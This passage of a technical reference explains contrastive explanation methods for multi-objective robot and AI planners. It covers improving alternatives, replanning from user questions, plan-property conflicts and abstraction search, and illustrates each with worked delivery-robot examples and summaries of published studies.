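The size of the penalty then matters as much as δ. The table below uses a target of 240 seconds and adds a fixed penalty per second of shortfall to the cost of each route's collisions and intrusion. It omits the tiny remaining weight on travel time. C and D are slower than A, so the first condition excludes them.

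*Which route the soft constraint selects, by penalty per second. Constructed for this reference.*

| Route | Collisions and intrusion | Seconds over target | Cost at $1 | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 60 | **$160** | $190 | $280 |
| E | $130 | 35 | $165 | **$182.50** | $235 |
| B | $200 | 0 | $200 | $200 | **$200** |

At $1 a second, the program returns A itself instead of an alternative, which the first condition permits because it allows a value equal to the chosen plan's. The designer has to exclude A in some other way or set the penalty above $1.20, where E becomes cheaper than A. Above $2, the program returns B. It would do so even with the impossible target of 230 seconds, so the robot would no longer claim that A is the fastest route.

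The penalty can also be nonlinear. If it grows with the square of the shortfall, missing the target by 60 seconds incurs almost three times the penalty of missing it by 35, so the program avoids large shortfalls more strongly. The solver can approximate this curve with short straight segments. Sukkerd and colleagues leave open how to choose the target and the penalty, but suggest that in a conversation the target might come from the user's question.

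### The compromise that goes unmentioned

A larger δ makes the contrast clearer but can hide the route the user would have wanted. For example, a user might agree with the robot about time and collisions but price an intrusion point at only $10 instead of the robot's $20.

*The five routes under the robot's weights and this user's.*

| Route | Cost to the robot | Cost to this user |
|---|---|---|
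| A | $400 | $370 |
| B | $440 | $380 |
| C | $470 | $440 |
| D | $450 | $440 |
| E | $405 | $365 |

With δ at 60 seconds for travel time, the robot tells her about B, C and D. She correctly calculates that each would cost her more than A and concludes that A is her best option. Everything the robot told her is true, but her conclusion is wrong because E, which the robot didn't mention, would cost her $5 less than A.

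Her loss is small. Among users who share the robot's weights for time and collisions, the three comparisons mislead those who weight an intrusion point at between about $6.67 and $15. Below that range B looks better than A, so the user knows that A is not her best route, and above it A is better than E. By the table's figures, users in this range lose at most a little over $8 a trip. In a building with more routes, the gap between the chosen plan and an unmentioned compromise could be much wider.

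In this table, E would be the better route to show. Each second it saves adds 0.002 expected collisions and 0.04 intrusion points, compared with about 0.0033 and 0.05 for B. So anyone who prefers B to A would also prefer E to A, whatever her weights, and she would learn from the comparison with E that A is not the best. But a very small δ isn't always safer. If the 295-second route existed, a search with a δ of 5 seconds or less would select it, and it would cost this user $383. She would reject it and never hear of E. A search with a δ of 20 seconds would find E whether or not that route existed, but the designer can't know that without already knowing the routes. Running the search with several values of δ would make it less likely to miss a route like E, but would require more computation and a longer explanation.

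Even with a well-chosen δ, the planner picks each alternative by the robot's weights for the remaining objectives, so it can leave out a route that the user would prefer. Suppose there were a route as fast as E, with 0.45 expected collisions but only 3 intrusion points. Its collisions and intrusion would cost the robot $150, compared with $130 for E, so the search would still return E. For a user who puts $50 on a collision and $30 on an intrusion point, A costs $400, E costs $407.50, and the omitted route would cost $387.50. She would choose A over E without seeing the route she would prefer to both. The robot's weights for collisions and intrusion, which she doesn't share, helped determine which alternatives she could use to judge its plan.

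### Alternatives that no weights would choose

A search with a limit can also return a plan that does not have the lowest total cost under any weights. Suppose a route takes 260 seconds and has 0.35 expected collisions and 5 intrusion points. It is Pareto-optimal, since E is slower and B has more collisions and intrusion. But the averages of B and E are 257.5 seconds, 0.325 collisions and 5 points, which are better on two objectives and equal on the third. Under any positive weights, the average cost of B and E is therefore lower than the cost of this route, so at least one of them has a lower cost than the route. A robot that minimizes a weighted sum of the objectives would never choose it.

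A time limit of 270 seconds excludes E. Of the two remaining routes, B has collision and intrusion costs of $200 and the 260-second route has costs of $170, so the search returns the 260-second route. If the robot could choose at random, a coin toss between B and E would be even better. The search therefore returns routes like this one only because the alternatives have to be deterministic.

Someone with an appointment in 270 seconds might reasonably choose this route over B, but it makes a weak comparison for a user who adds up weighted costs. If it beats A for her, B or E beats A by more, and if it doesn't, she learns little about E. The user who prices an intrusion point at $10 would find that this route costs her $380, reject it, and go on believing that A is best.

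### A map of all the plans

A designer can survey the plans that result from many different weights instead of choosing one alternative per objective. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* for a robot in a building with 69 locations, using the same three objectives. They ran the planner with 215 combinations of weights spread evenly over the possible range. They recorded each plan's weights, objective values and actions, then used standard statistical methods to look for patterns.

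*Principal component analysis* finds the few combinations of variables along which the plans differ most. The first two combinations accounted for about 75% of the variation. The plot showed, for example, that plans made with a heavy weight on intrusiveness tended to have longer trips and more collisions. A related method for non-numerical data found actions that tended to occur together, such as a sequence of moves through the same four locations.

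The researchers then sorted the plans into four clusters, a number they chose based on the data, and named the clusters by hand: collision-avoidant (34.9% of the plans), intrusiveness-avoidant (34.4%), fast (17.7%) and balanced (13%). These shares depend on how the researchers sampled the weights, so they don't show how many distinct routes of each kind the building has or how many people would want them.

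Finally, a *decision tree* showed which weights led to which action at a given location. At one private location, the robot went on to a public one if the weight on intrusiveness was high and the weight on collisions was low. With intermediate weights, it continued through another private location. With a low weight on intrusiveness and a high weight on travel time, it avoided the place entirely. In a second example, a fleet of simulated drones had to balance finding targets against the risk of being shot down, with weights that added up to 1. At one point in the mission, the drones descended if the weight on survival was below 0.82, kept their altitude if it was between 0.82 and 0.91, and climbed if it was higher. An operator can use such thresholds to see how much a weight would have to change to alter the behaviour.

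To test whether their method was feasible, Wohlrab and colleagues applied it to the robot and the drones and worked out what data 24 other example systems would need to supply. To measure how much it simplified the data, they compared the share of variables a reader could ignore with the share of variation that the first two components kept. A reader could ignore only 2 of the 22 variables in the robot's numerical data. For the drones' categorical data, which included their actions, a reader could ignore 45 of 80 variables, but the plot then captured only 56% of the variation. The evaluation did not measure whether people understood the tradeoffs better, and Wohlrab and colleagues say that usability was not their focus. They acknowledge that untrained people might find the plots hard to read, and propose the method for training people to set weights rather than for continuous use while a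 robot is working.

A survey like this could help with the missed compromise, because a robot could draw its comparisons from different clusters, and a user would expect to find a route like E in a "balanced" cluster. Wohlrab and colleagues did not test this. Sampling weights also misses any plan that is best only for a narrow range of weights between two samples, and it never finds the 260-second route, which no weights would select.

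### Similar numbers, different behaviour

The search for improving alternatives measures the similarity of two plans only by their objective values. Mone and colleagues tested how well such values reflect behaviour in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program learns a set of policies with different tradeoffs. They recorded 50 runs of each policy and trained a neural network to condense each run into three numbers describing its behaviour. They then used two scores to check whether policies with similar objective values also behaved alike. Both scores are close to 1 when a policy's nearest neighbours by objective values are also its nearest by behaviour.

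The researchers first used a simple game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. When the treasures lay along a smooth curve, the scores were 0.99 and 1.00. When they placed treasures on both sides of the starting point, the scores fell to 0.51 and 0.47, because policies with nearly the same values could send the submarine in opposite directions. If one side were hostile territory, someone who saw only the values would not know that a policy led there.

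There can be exceptions even when the overall score is high. The scores for a simulated hopping robot with 160 policies were about 0.95, yet two neighbouring policies moved in visibly different ways. One lunged forward with large movements, while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. The researchers found such pairs by plotting the difference in behaviour against the difference in objective values. For a simulated running robot, the pair they found this way looked much alike to a human observer. The method identifies pairs worth inspecting, but someone who knows the setting has to decide whether the difference matters. *TREX* (2026) also finds that most explanations of such policies summarise their values or highlight important states, and give little insight into the behaviour behind the tradeoffs.

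This complicates the advice to avoid alternatives that are too similar to the chosen plan. Suppose A's 3 intrusion points come from three semi-private rooms, and another route takes 298 seconds, with 0.22 expected collisions and 3 points from a single private office. Its numbers are almost the same as A's, and a δ of 20 seconds would exclude it. But it disturbs different people, and it might be the comparison they most want to hear. A designer could use diagnostics like those of Mone and colleagues to find such pairs in advance, then show both routes on a map or add an objective that distinguishes them.

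If that route took 302 seconds and had the same 0.20 expected collisions as A, A would dominate it, so the planner would never offer it. The diagnostics would not include it either, since they compare only Pareto-optimal policies. The people in the three semi-private rooms might gladly accept a two-second delay to avoid being disturbed, but they would learn about this route only if one of them asked for it.

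## Answering about an alternative the user names

Suppose the people in the three semi-private rooms ask why the robot doesn't stay out of them. The planner can add that condition to the problem and solve it again. The best route that avoids all three rooms is the 302-second one, which has a total cost of $402. The robot can then report that avoiding the rooms would add two seconds to the trip and take it through a private office instead.

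The five-slot sentence does not quite fit this answer, because the alternative does no better on any objective. Its only gain is what the people asked for, which the model leaves out, so the robot has to put their request in the slot for gains. If the robot then adds that the change is "not worth" two seconds, they can tell that none of its objectives favours leaving those particular rooms alone.

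### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues divide the procedure into five steps:

1. The user asks a question about the plan.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, a condition that the alternative must meet and the original plan does not.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning problem.
4. The planner solves the changed problem.
5. The system compares the new plan with the original one.

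When the user names the alternative, the planner leaves the robot's weights unchanged, whereas it reduces the weight of one objective when the robot picks the alternative itself. The user wants to know what the robot would have done if it had to comply with the request, so the planner should evaluate the possibilities as it normally does.

The new plan is usually worse than the original, and the differences between them show what the user would give up by getting the requested change. But many planners stop at a good plan instead of searching for the best, so the new plan may be better. Krarup and colleagues think the system should then acknowledge this and show where the improvement comes from. If the planner finds no plan, their system reports only that it found none. This does not prove that no plan exists, because the planner may have run out of time or memory.

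Their interface shows the two plans side by side, with both costs, and colours the actions that are new, missing or rescheduled. The user must work out how those actions affect the cost. For a robot with several objectives, the comparison template of Sukkerd and colleagues helps with this by listing the change in each objective.

### What people ask about plans

To find out what people would ask such a system, Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people aged 21 to 39 with no background in planning. The participants watched three animations: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot placing objects on a grid. They replayed each animation until they had no more questions, and wrote down each question and the moment that prompted it. They could ask anything about the first animation, but for the other two they could ask only about decisions or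 actions in the plan. On average, each person asked 11 questions and took 44 minutes.

Of the 168 questions, 157 were why-questions, 6 were what-questions and 5 were how-questions. Six of the why-questions were about the animation software, such as why a square had changed colour. The other 151, or 89.9% of all the questions, fell into seven types, and the researchers wrote a method for translating each type into a constraint.

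*The seven types of question in the study by Krarup and colleagues.*

| The user asks why ... | The new plan must ... | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| action A is in the plan | leave out A | 75 |
| the plan uses A at this point rather than B | use B at this point | 35 |
| A is not in the plan | include A | 17 |
| A comes before B | put B before A | 10 |
| A happens outside a certain period | allow A only within that period | 6 |
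| A happens at this time | move A earlier or later by a given amount | 6 |
| A does not happen in a certain period | include A in that period | 2 |

The instructions for the last two videos encouraged questions about actions, but 65 of the 67 questions about the first video were why-questions too. The number of contrastive questions is less clear, because the researchers counted a question about why an action happened as contrastive even if it named no alternative. They took the alternative to be that the action did not happen. Participants expected a specific other action instead in only 35 cases. One person asked why a son had changed places with a fisherman, and thought the fisherman should have picked up the daughter.

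None of the seven types covers requests for a better value on an objective, such as a quieter route. People who watch an animation see a plan's actions but not its costs, so the study can't show how often they would ask about costs if they knew them.

### Two translations in a warehouse

Krarup and colleagues illustrate the translations with two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry. The robots must take one pallet to shelf 6 and move another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot that isn't holding a pallet must set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and the two robots can't be at the same shelf at the same time. In the original plan, Tom sets up both shelves and then drives on to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets. The plan takes 20.0 minutes and is judged only by its duration.

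Tom passes the second pallet early, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. The translation adds a fact to the model, "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6", which is false at the start. Loading the pallet makes it true, and the goal now requires it to be true at the end. Any ordinary planner can solve the changed problem, because a plan without that action fails to reach the goal. In the new plan, Tom sets up both shelves, goes back for the pallet and delivers it. Jerry has to wait until shelf 6 is free, and the job takes 23.5 minutes.

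Another user might ask why Tom drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2, which looks pointless once both shelves are ready. This time the translation adds the fact "Tom has not driven from shelf 1 to shelf 2". This fact is true at the start, and the goal requires it to be true at the end. The drive makes it permanently false, so every plan that includes the drive fails. The planner returns the same 23.5-minute plan as for the first question. Tom's drive lets Jerry reach shelf 1, and without it Tom has to deliver the second pallet.

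To answer "why A here rather than B?", the planner keeps the plan up to that point, replaces A with B and replans from there. In *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning*, Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues describe a robot that has to visit five places. A user asks why the robot doesn't drive to the fourth place earlier, when it is close by. The answer is that no path leads out of the fourth place, so the robot would be stuck there with two places still to visit. When replanning with B does produce a plan, this method can exaggerate the cost of choosing B, because the robot made its earlier moves in preparation for A.

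A planner may also satisfy a constraint in a way the user did not intend. When Tom had to set up shelf 4, the planner sent him to do it and then continued with the original plan. This took three extra minutes, and nobody used the shelf. Krarup and colleagues wrote a stricter translation that requires the action to contribute to a goal. This produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. Similarly, a delivery robot required to use a certain hallway might drive into it, turn round and take route A.

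Replanning was usually fast enough for a conversation. Krarup and colleagues generated random questions about problems from planning competitions. For each problem they report, the median question added less than 4 seconds to the original planning time. In the most extreme problem, replanning took anywhere from 245 seconds less to 117 seconds more than the original planning. These are the times to find a first plan, which is not necessarily the best one.

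### When several plans fit the question

Few questions specify a whole plan. Suppose that routes B, C and D pass through the building's atrium, while A and E do not. Someone who asks "why not go through the atrium?" could mean any of the three, which cost $440, $470 and $450.

The planner should return B, the cheapest route through the atrium, because if B costs $40 more than A, every route through the atrium costs at least $40 more. A comparison with C would also be accurate, but it would not rule out another atrium route that beats A, and it would make going through the atrium seem to add $70 instead of $40.

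When a planner stops at the first valid plan, finding the best one takes more work. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) describes a tool that does this extra work for systems such as cars, which combine discrete decisions with continuously changing quantities. The user asks a question through a web page and chooses one of two planners. The tool then replans repeatedly to find the best plan that fits the question, measured by, for example, duration or number of actions. Sarwar also developed a way to prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists, so a user can tell an impossible request from a planner's failure to find a plan.

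The best plan by the robot's weights may be the wrong one to show a particular user, just as when the robot picks the alternative itself. The person who would pay $50 to avoid an intrusion point would hear about B and conclude that going through the atrium is a bad idea, even though her best route, D, also goes through it.

### Questions about policies

Sukkerd and colleagues extended the idea to MDPs. Zhao and Sukkerd (2019), in *Interactive Explanation for Planning-Based Systems*, presented early work on letting people ask "why" and "why not" about specific behaviours. By November 2021, Garlan's slides described a method in which the planner turns a query into a formula of *linear temporal logic*. Formulas in this logic describe what happens over time, using operators such as "not", "next" and "until". In the slides' example, an obstacle blocks the robot's way and the user asks why the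 robot doesn't wait until somebody moves it. With U for "until" and ¬ for "not", the formula is:

Wait U ¬Obstacle

To plan under this formula, the planner must track whether the robot has fulfilled it yet. It does this with an *automaton*, a simple machine that changes state as events occur. The automaton for the example has three states. It starts in a waiting state and moves to a satisfied state once the obstacle is gone, or to a failed state if the robot stops waiting while the obstacle is still there.

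The planner then combines the automaton with the MDP into a larger MDP, called their *product*. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where *s* is the robot's situation and *q* is the state of the automaton. The transition probabilities come from the original problem:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if this step takes the automaton from *q* to *q′*, and 0 otherwise

The planner looks for a policy that completes the task with the automaton in the satisfied state. Each action still adds the same amounts to travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, so the robot can compare the new policy with the old one on every objective.

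For the atrium question, the automaton needs only two states, "not yet visited" and "visited", so the product has at most twice as many states as the original MDP. The new policy can also take different actions in the same place, such as turning left at a junction before visiting the atrium and right afterwards. A policy for the original MDP could not do this unless its states already recorded the visit. Requiring at least one visit on average would be simpler but not enough, because a robot that went through the atrium twice on half its trips and never on the others would meet that requirement.

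A policy may also satisfy a formula on some trips and not on others. If nobody moves the obstacle, the robot can wait forever without satisfying the request. A planner therefore needs a minimum probability of success at which a policy counts as satisfying the request.

Sometimes no policy can satisfy a query, for example if the user names a sequence of places and a locked door separates two of them. Garlan's slides propose that the planner then find the closest match, a plan that fulfils as much of the query as possible. The slides describe this for the simple case in which the user specifies a sequence of states, and leave more general formulas, which the planner would treat as soft constraints, to future work.

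The user can then refine the question. Each new constraint can be added to an earlier one or to the original problem, so the questions form a tree. If the user who cares about quiet asks for a route through the atrium with fewer intrusion points than A, the planner returns D. Krarup and colleagues point out that, for any valid plan, some series of constraints leaves that plan as the only solution. But she would have to think of the right question, and nothing in the comparison with B suggests that a quiet route through the atrium exists. *RADAR-X*, by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, combines answers about a user's alternative with suggestions for revised plans, which could save her some of the guessing.

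Work on the repeated queries was still in progress in 2021, and Garlan presented only a design for testing them with users. Participants would receive a set of preferences, see the robot's plan and ask about an alternative. They would then judge whether the plan was the best one for them.

### What every such plan must give up

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, object to answering with a single new plan, because it may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. For example, route B goes through the atrium and is a minute faster than A, with twice the collisions and twice the intrusion points. Routes C and D also go through the atrium, but both are slower than A and no riskier. A user shown only B might therefore wrongly conclude that going through the atrium saves time but is risky.

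Eifler and colleagues instead state what all plans with the requested property have in common. A *plan property* is anything that is true or false of a plan, such as "delivers package 1" or "avoids the main road". One property excludes another if no plan has both. When a user asks "why doesn't the plan have this property?", the answer lists the other properties that every plan with that property would have to give up.

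In one example, two trucks have to deliver three packages to different places. One truck has 13 units of fuel and the other has none. If a user asks why the plan doesn't deliver the first package, the answer is that every possible plan that delivers it leaves at least one of the other two undelivered. With 16 units of fuel, all three could be delivered.

The three deliveries form a *minimal conflict*, meaning that a plan can make any two of them but not all three. To find all such conflicts, the program first uses a planner to check whether any plan has every property on a list. If none does, it removes one property at a time and tests the smaller sets until it reaches sets that a plan can satisfy. It can also start with no properties and add them one by one. Either way, the number of tests can double with each additional property, so a list of ten could require about a thousand. A specific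 question needs fewer tests, because the program can fix the requested property and vary only the others.

The method also works for properties of the route. In a version of the example with more fuel, a user asks why the plan doesn't avoid a road with heavy traffic. One answer is that a single truck could not deliver all the packages without that road.

Eifler and colleagues tested the search for all conflicts on 1,517 planning problems, with budgets too small to achieve every goal. When the budget was a quarter of what achieving every goal would require, the most successful version of their program finished within 30 minutes on 1,026 problems. At three quarters, the most successful version finished on 580. A planner that only had to find the best plan within the budget solved 1,088 problems at the smaller budget and 705 at the larger one. There were usually few conflicts, but one type of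 problem had an average of 783 at the tightest budget, far too many to read out to a user.

### Conflicts when outcomes are uncertain

In *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (2024), Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues extended the method to MDPs. The same policy may avoid a storm on some trips and not on others, so a property has to include a threshold. It either requires a condition to hold with at least a given probability or limits an expected cost, such as travel time.

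In their example, an aircraft flies across a small grid to an airport, and the wind may push it one cell to the left at each step. The pilot wants to avoid both a thunderstorm and an area with heavy traffic. The policy most likely to avoid the storm does so with a probability of about 0.78, but avoids the traffic with a probability of only 0.168. Another policy lowers the probability of avoiding the storm to 0.752 and raises the probability of avoiding the traffic to 0.36. No policy with any chance of avoiding the storm has a higher probability of avoiding the traffic. If the expected flight length is limited to 3 steps, the aircraft has no chance of avoiding the storm, and with a limit of 5 steps, its probability of avoiding the storm is at most 0.752.

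The same kind of answer works for the delivery robot. No route in the table goes through the atrium in at most 300 seconds with at most 0.20 expected collisions. A meets both limits but does not go through the atrium. B goes through it within the time limit but has too many expected collisions, while C and D go through it with few enough expected collisions but take too long. The robot can therefore answer that any route through the atrium would take more than 300 seconds or have more than 0.20 expected collisions.

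The designer can make the answer more precise by adding thresholds. Suppose the time limits are 300, 350 and 400 seconds, and the fastest route through the atrium with no more collisions than A takes 390 seconds. The program reports only the loosest limit that still causes a conflict, so the user learns only that any such route takes more than 350 seconds. Each added threshold also increases the number of combinations the program may have to test.

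This is probably harder than ordinary planning. Real problems are usually written as a short list of variables and actions, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For problems in this form, Steinmetz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a deterministic policy can satisfy two or more properties is NEXP-complete. With one property, it is EXP-complete, as is finding a policy at all. Most researchers expect NEXP-complete problems to be harder in the worst case, though nobody has proved that EXP and NEXP differ.

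The researchers' most successful method produced the explanation within 30 minutes for 497 of 1,047 test problems. A planner that only had to maximise the probability of reaching the goal solved 921. When the researchers allowed policies with random choices, the number of explanations rose to 609, so most of the difficulty seems to come from handling several limits at once rather than from requiring deterministic policies.

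Steinmetz and colleagues also tried calculating all the Pareto-optimal combinations of values in advance. Each question can then be answered in a fraction of a second, which would suit a user with many questions. But the preparation is often too slow. It never finished in time on a set of 75 search-and-rescue problems, because there were too many combinations with almost the same values.

### One plan or a general statement

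The objection by Eifler and colleagues applies to the individual differences between two plans, but not to the difference in total cost if the new plan is the best that fits the question. Every route through the atrium costs the robot at least $40 more than A, but route B's extra collisions are not a consequence of going through the atrium. A robot that gives the $40 figure and explains that it applies to every such route has already made a general statement, and has had to solve one extra planning problem to do so.

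However, that statement depends on the robot's weights, unlike a conflict between properties. The user who cares about quiet may reject the robot's $40, because by her own weights D is $10 better than A. But she can't dispute that every route through the atrium either takes more than 300 seconds or has more than 0.20 expected collisions. The conflict also shows her that she could accept a longer trip instead of a riskier one, which she can't see from the comparison with B. If she then asks for the best route through the atrium with at most 0.20 expected collisions, the planner returns D.

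A general statement alone would not have been enough for her, because she would have had no route to look at on a map and would not have learned that D has only 1 intrusion point. It also covers only the properties on the list, so someone has to anticipate what users will care about. For a single question, replanning takes less computation and gives the user a plan the robot can carry out. The search for conflicts is more useful when she doesn't know what to ask next.

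Neither answer explains why the building has no quick and safe route through the atrium. Eifler and colleagues leave such questions open, but suggest finding the smallest relaxation of the problem that would remove the conflict.

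## Finding why the alternative scores worse

When a user asks why the robot avoids the atrium, it answers that B, the best route through the atrium, has 0.20 more expected collisions than A. This doesn't explain why B is riskier. If the robot added that boxes clutter one of B's corridors, the user would know why and could have the boxes moved.

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) classifies answers to "why A rather than B?" by what they refer to. A cost-based answer is that A costs less, a constraint-based answer names a condition that B breaks, and an environment-based answer points to something in the surroundings that someone could change. The cause can also lie in the planner. In one test, a planner with a 10-second limit missed a path to the left of a table that it found when it had 30 seconds. Twenty-nine roboticists rated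 this explanation and three others, and the median satisfaction rating for each was 6 out of 7. But three of the roboticists also wanted to know what made the left-hand path take longer to find, such as a narrow passage.

### Removing conditions until the costs match

In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) developed a way for a program to find by itself why an alternative plan scores worse. Suppose a user asks why a delivery plan uses truck 1 rather than truck 2. The planner returns a longer plan when it has to use truck 2. If the program then deletes the weight limit on a bridge and plans again, truck 2 can cross the bridge too, and the two plans are equally long. The weight limit is therefore a cause of the difference, while truck 2's longer route is only a result. A version of the problem that leaves out some condition, duration or limit is called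 an *abstraction*.

The search has four steps:

1. The program removes one feature from both the original problem and the constrained one.
2. The planner solves both again.
3. If the two new plans have equal or nearly equal costs, the program reports the feature as a cause.
4. Otherwise it tries other features, then combinations of two or more.

In the worked example, a driver has to deliver cereal to one place and meat to another. The cereal's destination is 10 minutes from the depot, the meat's is 20, and the two are 15 minutes apart. Meat spoils after 22 minutes without refrigeration. With the refrigerated truck, the driver delivers the cereal first and finishes in 25 minutes, but the ordinary truck has to deliver the meat first, and the trip takes 35. If the program removes the spoiling deadline, either truck can deliver the cereal first and finish in 25 minutes, so the deadline accounts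 for the whole difference.

The program has other ways to change the model. It can delete a fact everywhere, such as whether a truck is refrigerated, or only from an action's conditions, so that a delivery no longer requires fresh meat. It can also let the planner choose how long an action takes. Every plan that was valid before a change must stay valid after it, which rules out some simplifications that look harmless. For example, if the program deleted an effect that makes a fact false, an action that needs the fact to be false might become impossible.

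### Convergence and perturbation

Letting the planner choose any driving time would also make the two trucks equal, since both trips would take almost no time. But this would change the original plan as much as the alternative, and it would reveal nothing about the trucks. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, define two measures that expose the problem. The *degree of convergence* is the share of the cost difference that a removal eliminates. The *degree of perturbation* is how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan, as a share of that cost:

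convergence = 1 − |M(π<sub>α</sub>) − M(π<sub>cα</sub>)| / |M(π) − M(π<sub>c</sub>)|

perturbation = |M(π) − M(π<sub>α</sub>)| / M(π)

M is the cost of a plan, π is the original plan, and π<sub>c</sub> is the plan that meets the user's constraint. The subscript α marks the corresponding plans after the removal. Removing the spoiling deadline gives a convergence of 1 − 0/10 = 1 and a perturbation of 0/25 = 0, which is the ideal result. Reducing all driving times to zero also gives a convergence of 1, but a perturbation of 25/25 = 1.

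The trucks' plans differ only in duration, but the measures work for any total cost, including the robot's. Suppose boxes in one corridor cause 0.20 of route B's expected collisions. As in the earlier examples, B's intrusion points come from two private offices and A's from three semi-private rooms. No other route passes through these places.

*What different removals do to the question "why not go through the atrium?" Constructed for this reference.*

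| Feature removed | Best route overall | Best route through the atrium | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, $400 | B, $440 | – | – |
| All the boxes | A or B, $400 | B, $400 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the boxes (0.10 collisions) | A, $400 | B, $420 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The privacy of one office on B | B, $380 | B, $380 | 1 | 0.05 |
| All driving time | D, $60 | D, $60 | 1 | 0.85 |
| The privacy of the three rooms on A | A, $340 | B, $440 | −1.5 | 0.15 |

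Convergence is negative in the last row because the removal helps only A and widens the gap from $40 to $100. The fraction in the convergence formula exceeds 1 in cases like this one, although Krarup and colleagues state that it can't.

B's intrusiveness costs the robot $60 more than A's, but a user who hears only that the boxes are the ideal cause might think intrusiveness played no part. Any change worth $40 to B would close the gap, so changing the boxes is only one of several changes that would suffice. A robot with several objectives could run the test on each one separately. The boxes would then account for all of B's extra collisions and none of its extra intrusiveness.

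Even the small delivery problem had many possible causes. The program tried 585 combinations of removals. Of these, 489 made the costs equal or nearly equal, and eight tied for best. One of the eight removed the spoiling deadline. Another removed the fact that records which truck the goods are in, so the planner used the refrigerated truck at the depot to cool meat that the ordinary truck was carrying across town. This removal passes the test as well as removing the deadline does, but it would confuse anyone who had asked about the trucks.

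### How people explain the same differences

To find out which causes people would choose, Krarup and colleagues recruited 20 English speakers aged 18 to 57. Each participant saw four planning problems (a delivery, a satellite, a building project and a planetary rover) and the best plan for each. The researchers then added a constraint that made the plan worse or the task impossible, and asked for an explanation. They asked two questions per problem and collected 160 explanations.

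The researchers classified 123 of the participants' answers as causal and 37 as descriptive. In one satellite question, a constraint forces the satellite to use two cameras instead of one. One participant gave a cause, writing that the first camera can't take both types of image. Another only described the plan, writing that two instruments mean more steps. By the researchers' count, 80.7% of what participants wrote came from sources other than the plans, such as the problem description and their own reasoning about what would otherwise have happened. A template that only compares the objective values of two plans leaves out most of this material.

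The researchers matched 151 of the explanations, or 94%, to at least one abstraction. This was a lenient test, because they counted features that people gave as reasons even if removing them made no difference. The effect of removing each feature is more informative. Across the 265 abstractions they extracted, removal eliminated the whole difference in 159 cases (60%), part of it in 58 and none of it in 48. In 127 of the 159 cases, the researchers also judged that the original plan's cost stayed the same.

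Some of those judgments are hard to reconcile with the formula. In the delivery task, participants blamed driving time 21 times, and the researchers recorded its removal as having no effect on the original plan's cost. But a planner that could choose any driving time would shorten the original plan too.

The 48 irrelevant reasons show that people's explanations are an imperfect model for a robot's. Several participants thought the satellite's task took longer because the second camera had to be switched on and calibrated. But the satellite can do this while it does other things, so the camera setup added no time.

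People may also have good reasons to give only part of the cause. One question asked why a large, unrefrigerated truck could not do the deliveries at all, and sixteen explanations mentioned that it was too heavy for the bridge. The researchers scored this cause as partial because, without the weight limit, the truck could make the deliveries but would still be slower than the refrigerated truck. Yet the weight limit does explain why the task was impossible. Such questions are awkward for the convergence formula because it needs a cost for a plan that doesn't exist. The researchers substitute a large penalty, and the larger it is, the closer to 1 the score for any removal that makes the task possible.

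Krarup and colleagues predicted that each explanation would correspond to a single abstraction, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Only 71 of the 151 explanations did, while 43 corresponded to two abstractions and 37 to three or more. Four other results were significant at the 0.01 level: most explanations were causal, most matched an abstraction, most abstractions removed the whole difference, and most of those left the original cost unchanged. The tests compared each share with 50%, a baseline for which the researchers had no evidence, and treated eight answers from the same person as independent. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and leave confirmation to later work.

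The participants wrote explanations but did not receive any. The study therefore gives designers an idea of what people say when they explain a plan, but no evidence that such explanations help a listener.

### Minutes rather than seconds

The 2024 search found its first suitable abstraction in 20 seconds for the simple delivery problem. For a rover that could no longer sample soil or rock, it took 10,295 seconds, almost three hours, because the program had to remove two conditions together. Krarup and colleagues point out that mission teams may spend several hours planning one day of a rover's work, so a long wait can be acceptable.

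*Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests fewer combinations. Removing a deadline and then a weight limit has the same effect as removing them in the opposite order, so the program tests each combination only once. When a set of removals makes the costs equal, the program skips every larger set that contains it, since further removals can only change the original plan more. This reason for preferring small sets doesn't depend on the failed prediction about single abstractions.

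The program can also try the most promising removals first. The researchers compared three ways to rank them: by how close they bring the two costs, by how little they change the cost of the original plan, and by how few of its actions they change.

*Average time to find an abstraction in the 2026 experiments, in seconds. An ideal abstraction has a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0.*

| Order of search | First that makes the costs equal | First ideal one |
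|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 323 | 429 |
| Closest costs | 232 | 339 |
| Least change in the original cost | 252 | 356 |
| Fewest changed actions | 218 | 327 |

These averages cover only problems on which all versions succeeded. The test problems came from planning competitions, and the researchers added constraints at random, so the times for questions that people ask in practice could be quite different.

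Even the fastest version takes more than three and a half minutes on average, which is too long for someone waiting in a corridor. Most of this time goes into solving planning problems, so a better ranking would save only a limited amount of time. Replanning for a single question is usually much quicker, so a robot could give the comparison right away and the cause later, or search for the causes behind common questions overnight. The researchers did not test whether people find the resulting explanations satisfactory, leaving that to future work.

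A robot that learned its behaviour by trial and error may have no written conditions to remove. *TREX* instead groups short segments of recorded behaviour, retrains the policy without one group, and measures how the score on each objective changes. For a simulated running robot that weighted speed and energy saving equally, leaving out the segments with short, slow hops raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%.

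### Changing the map until the user's route wins

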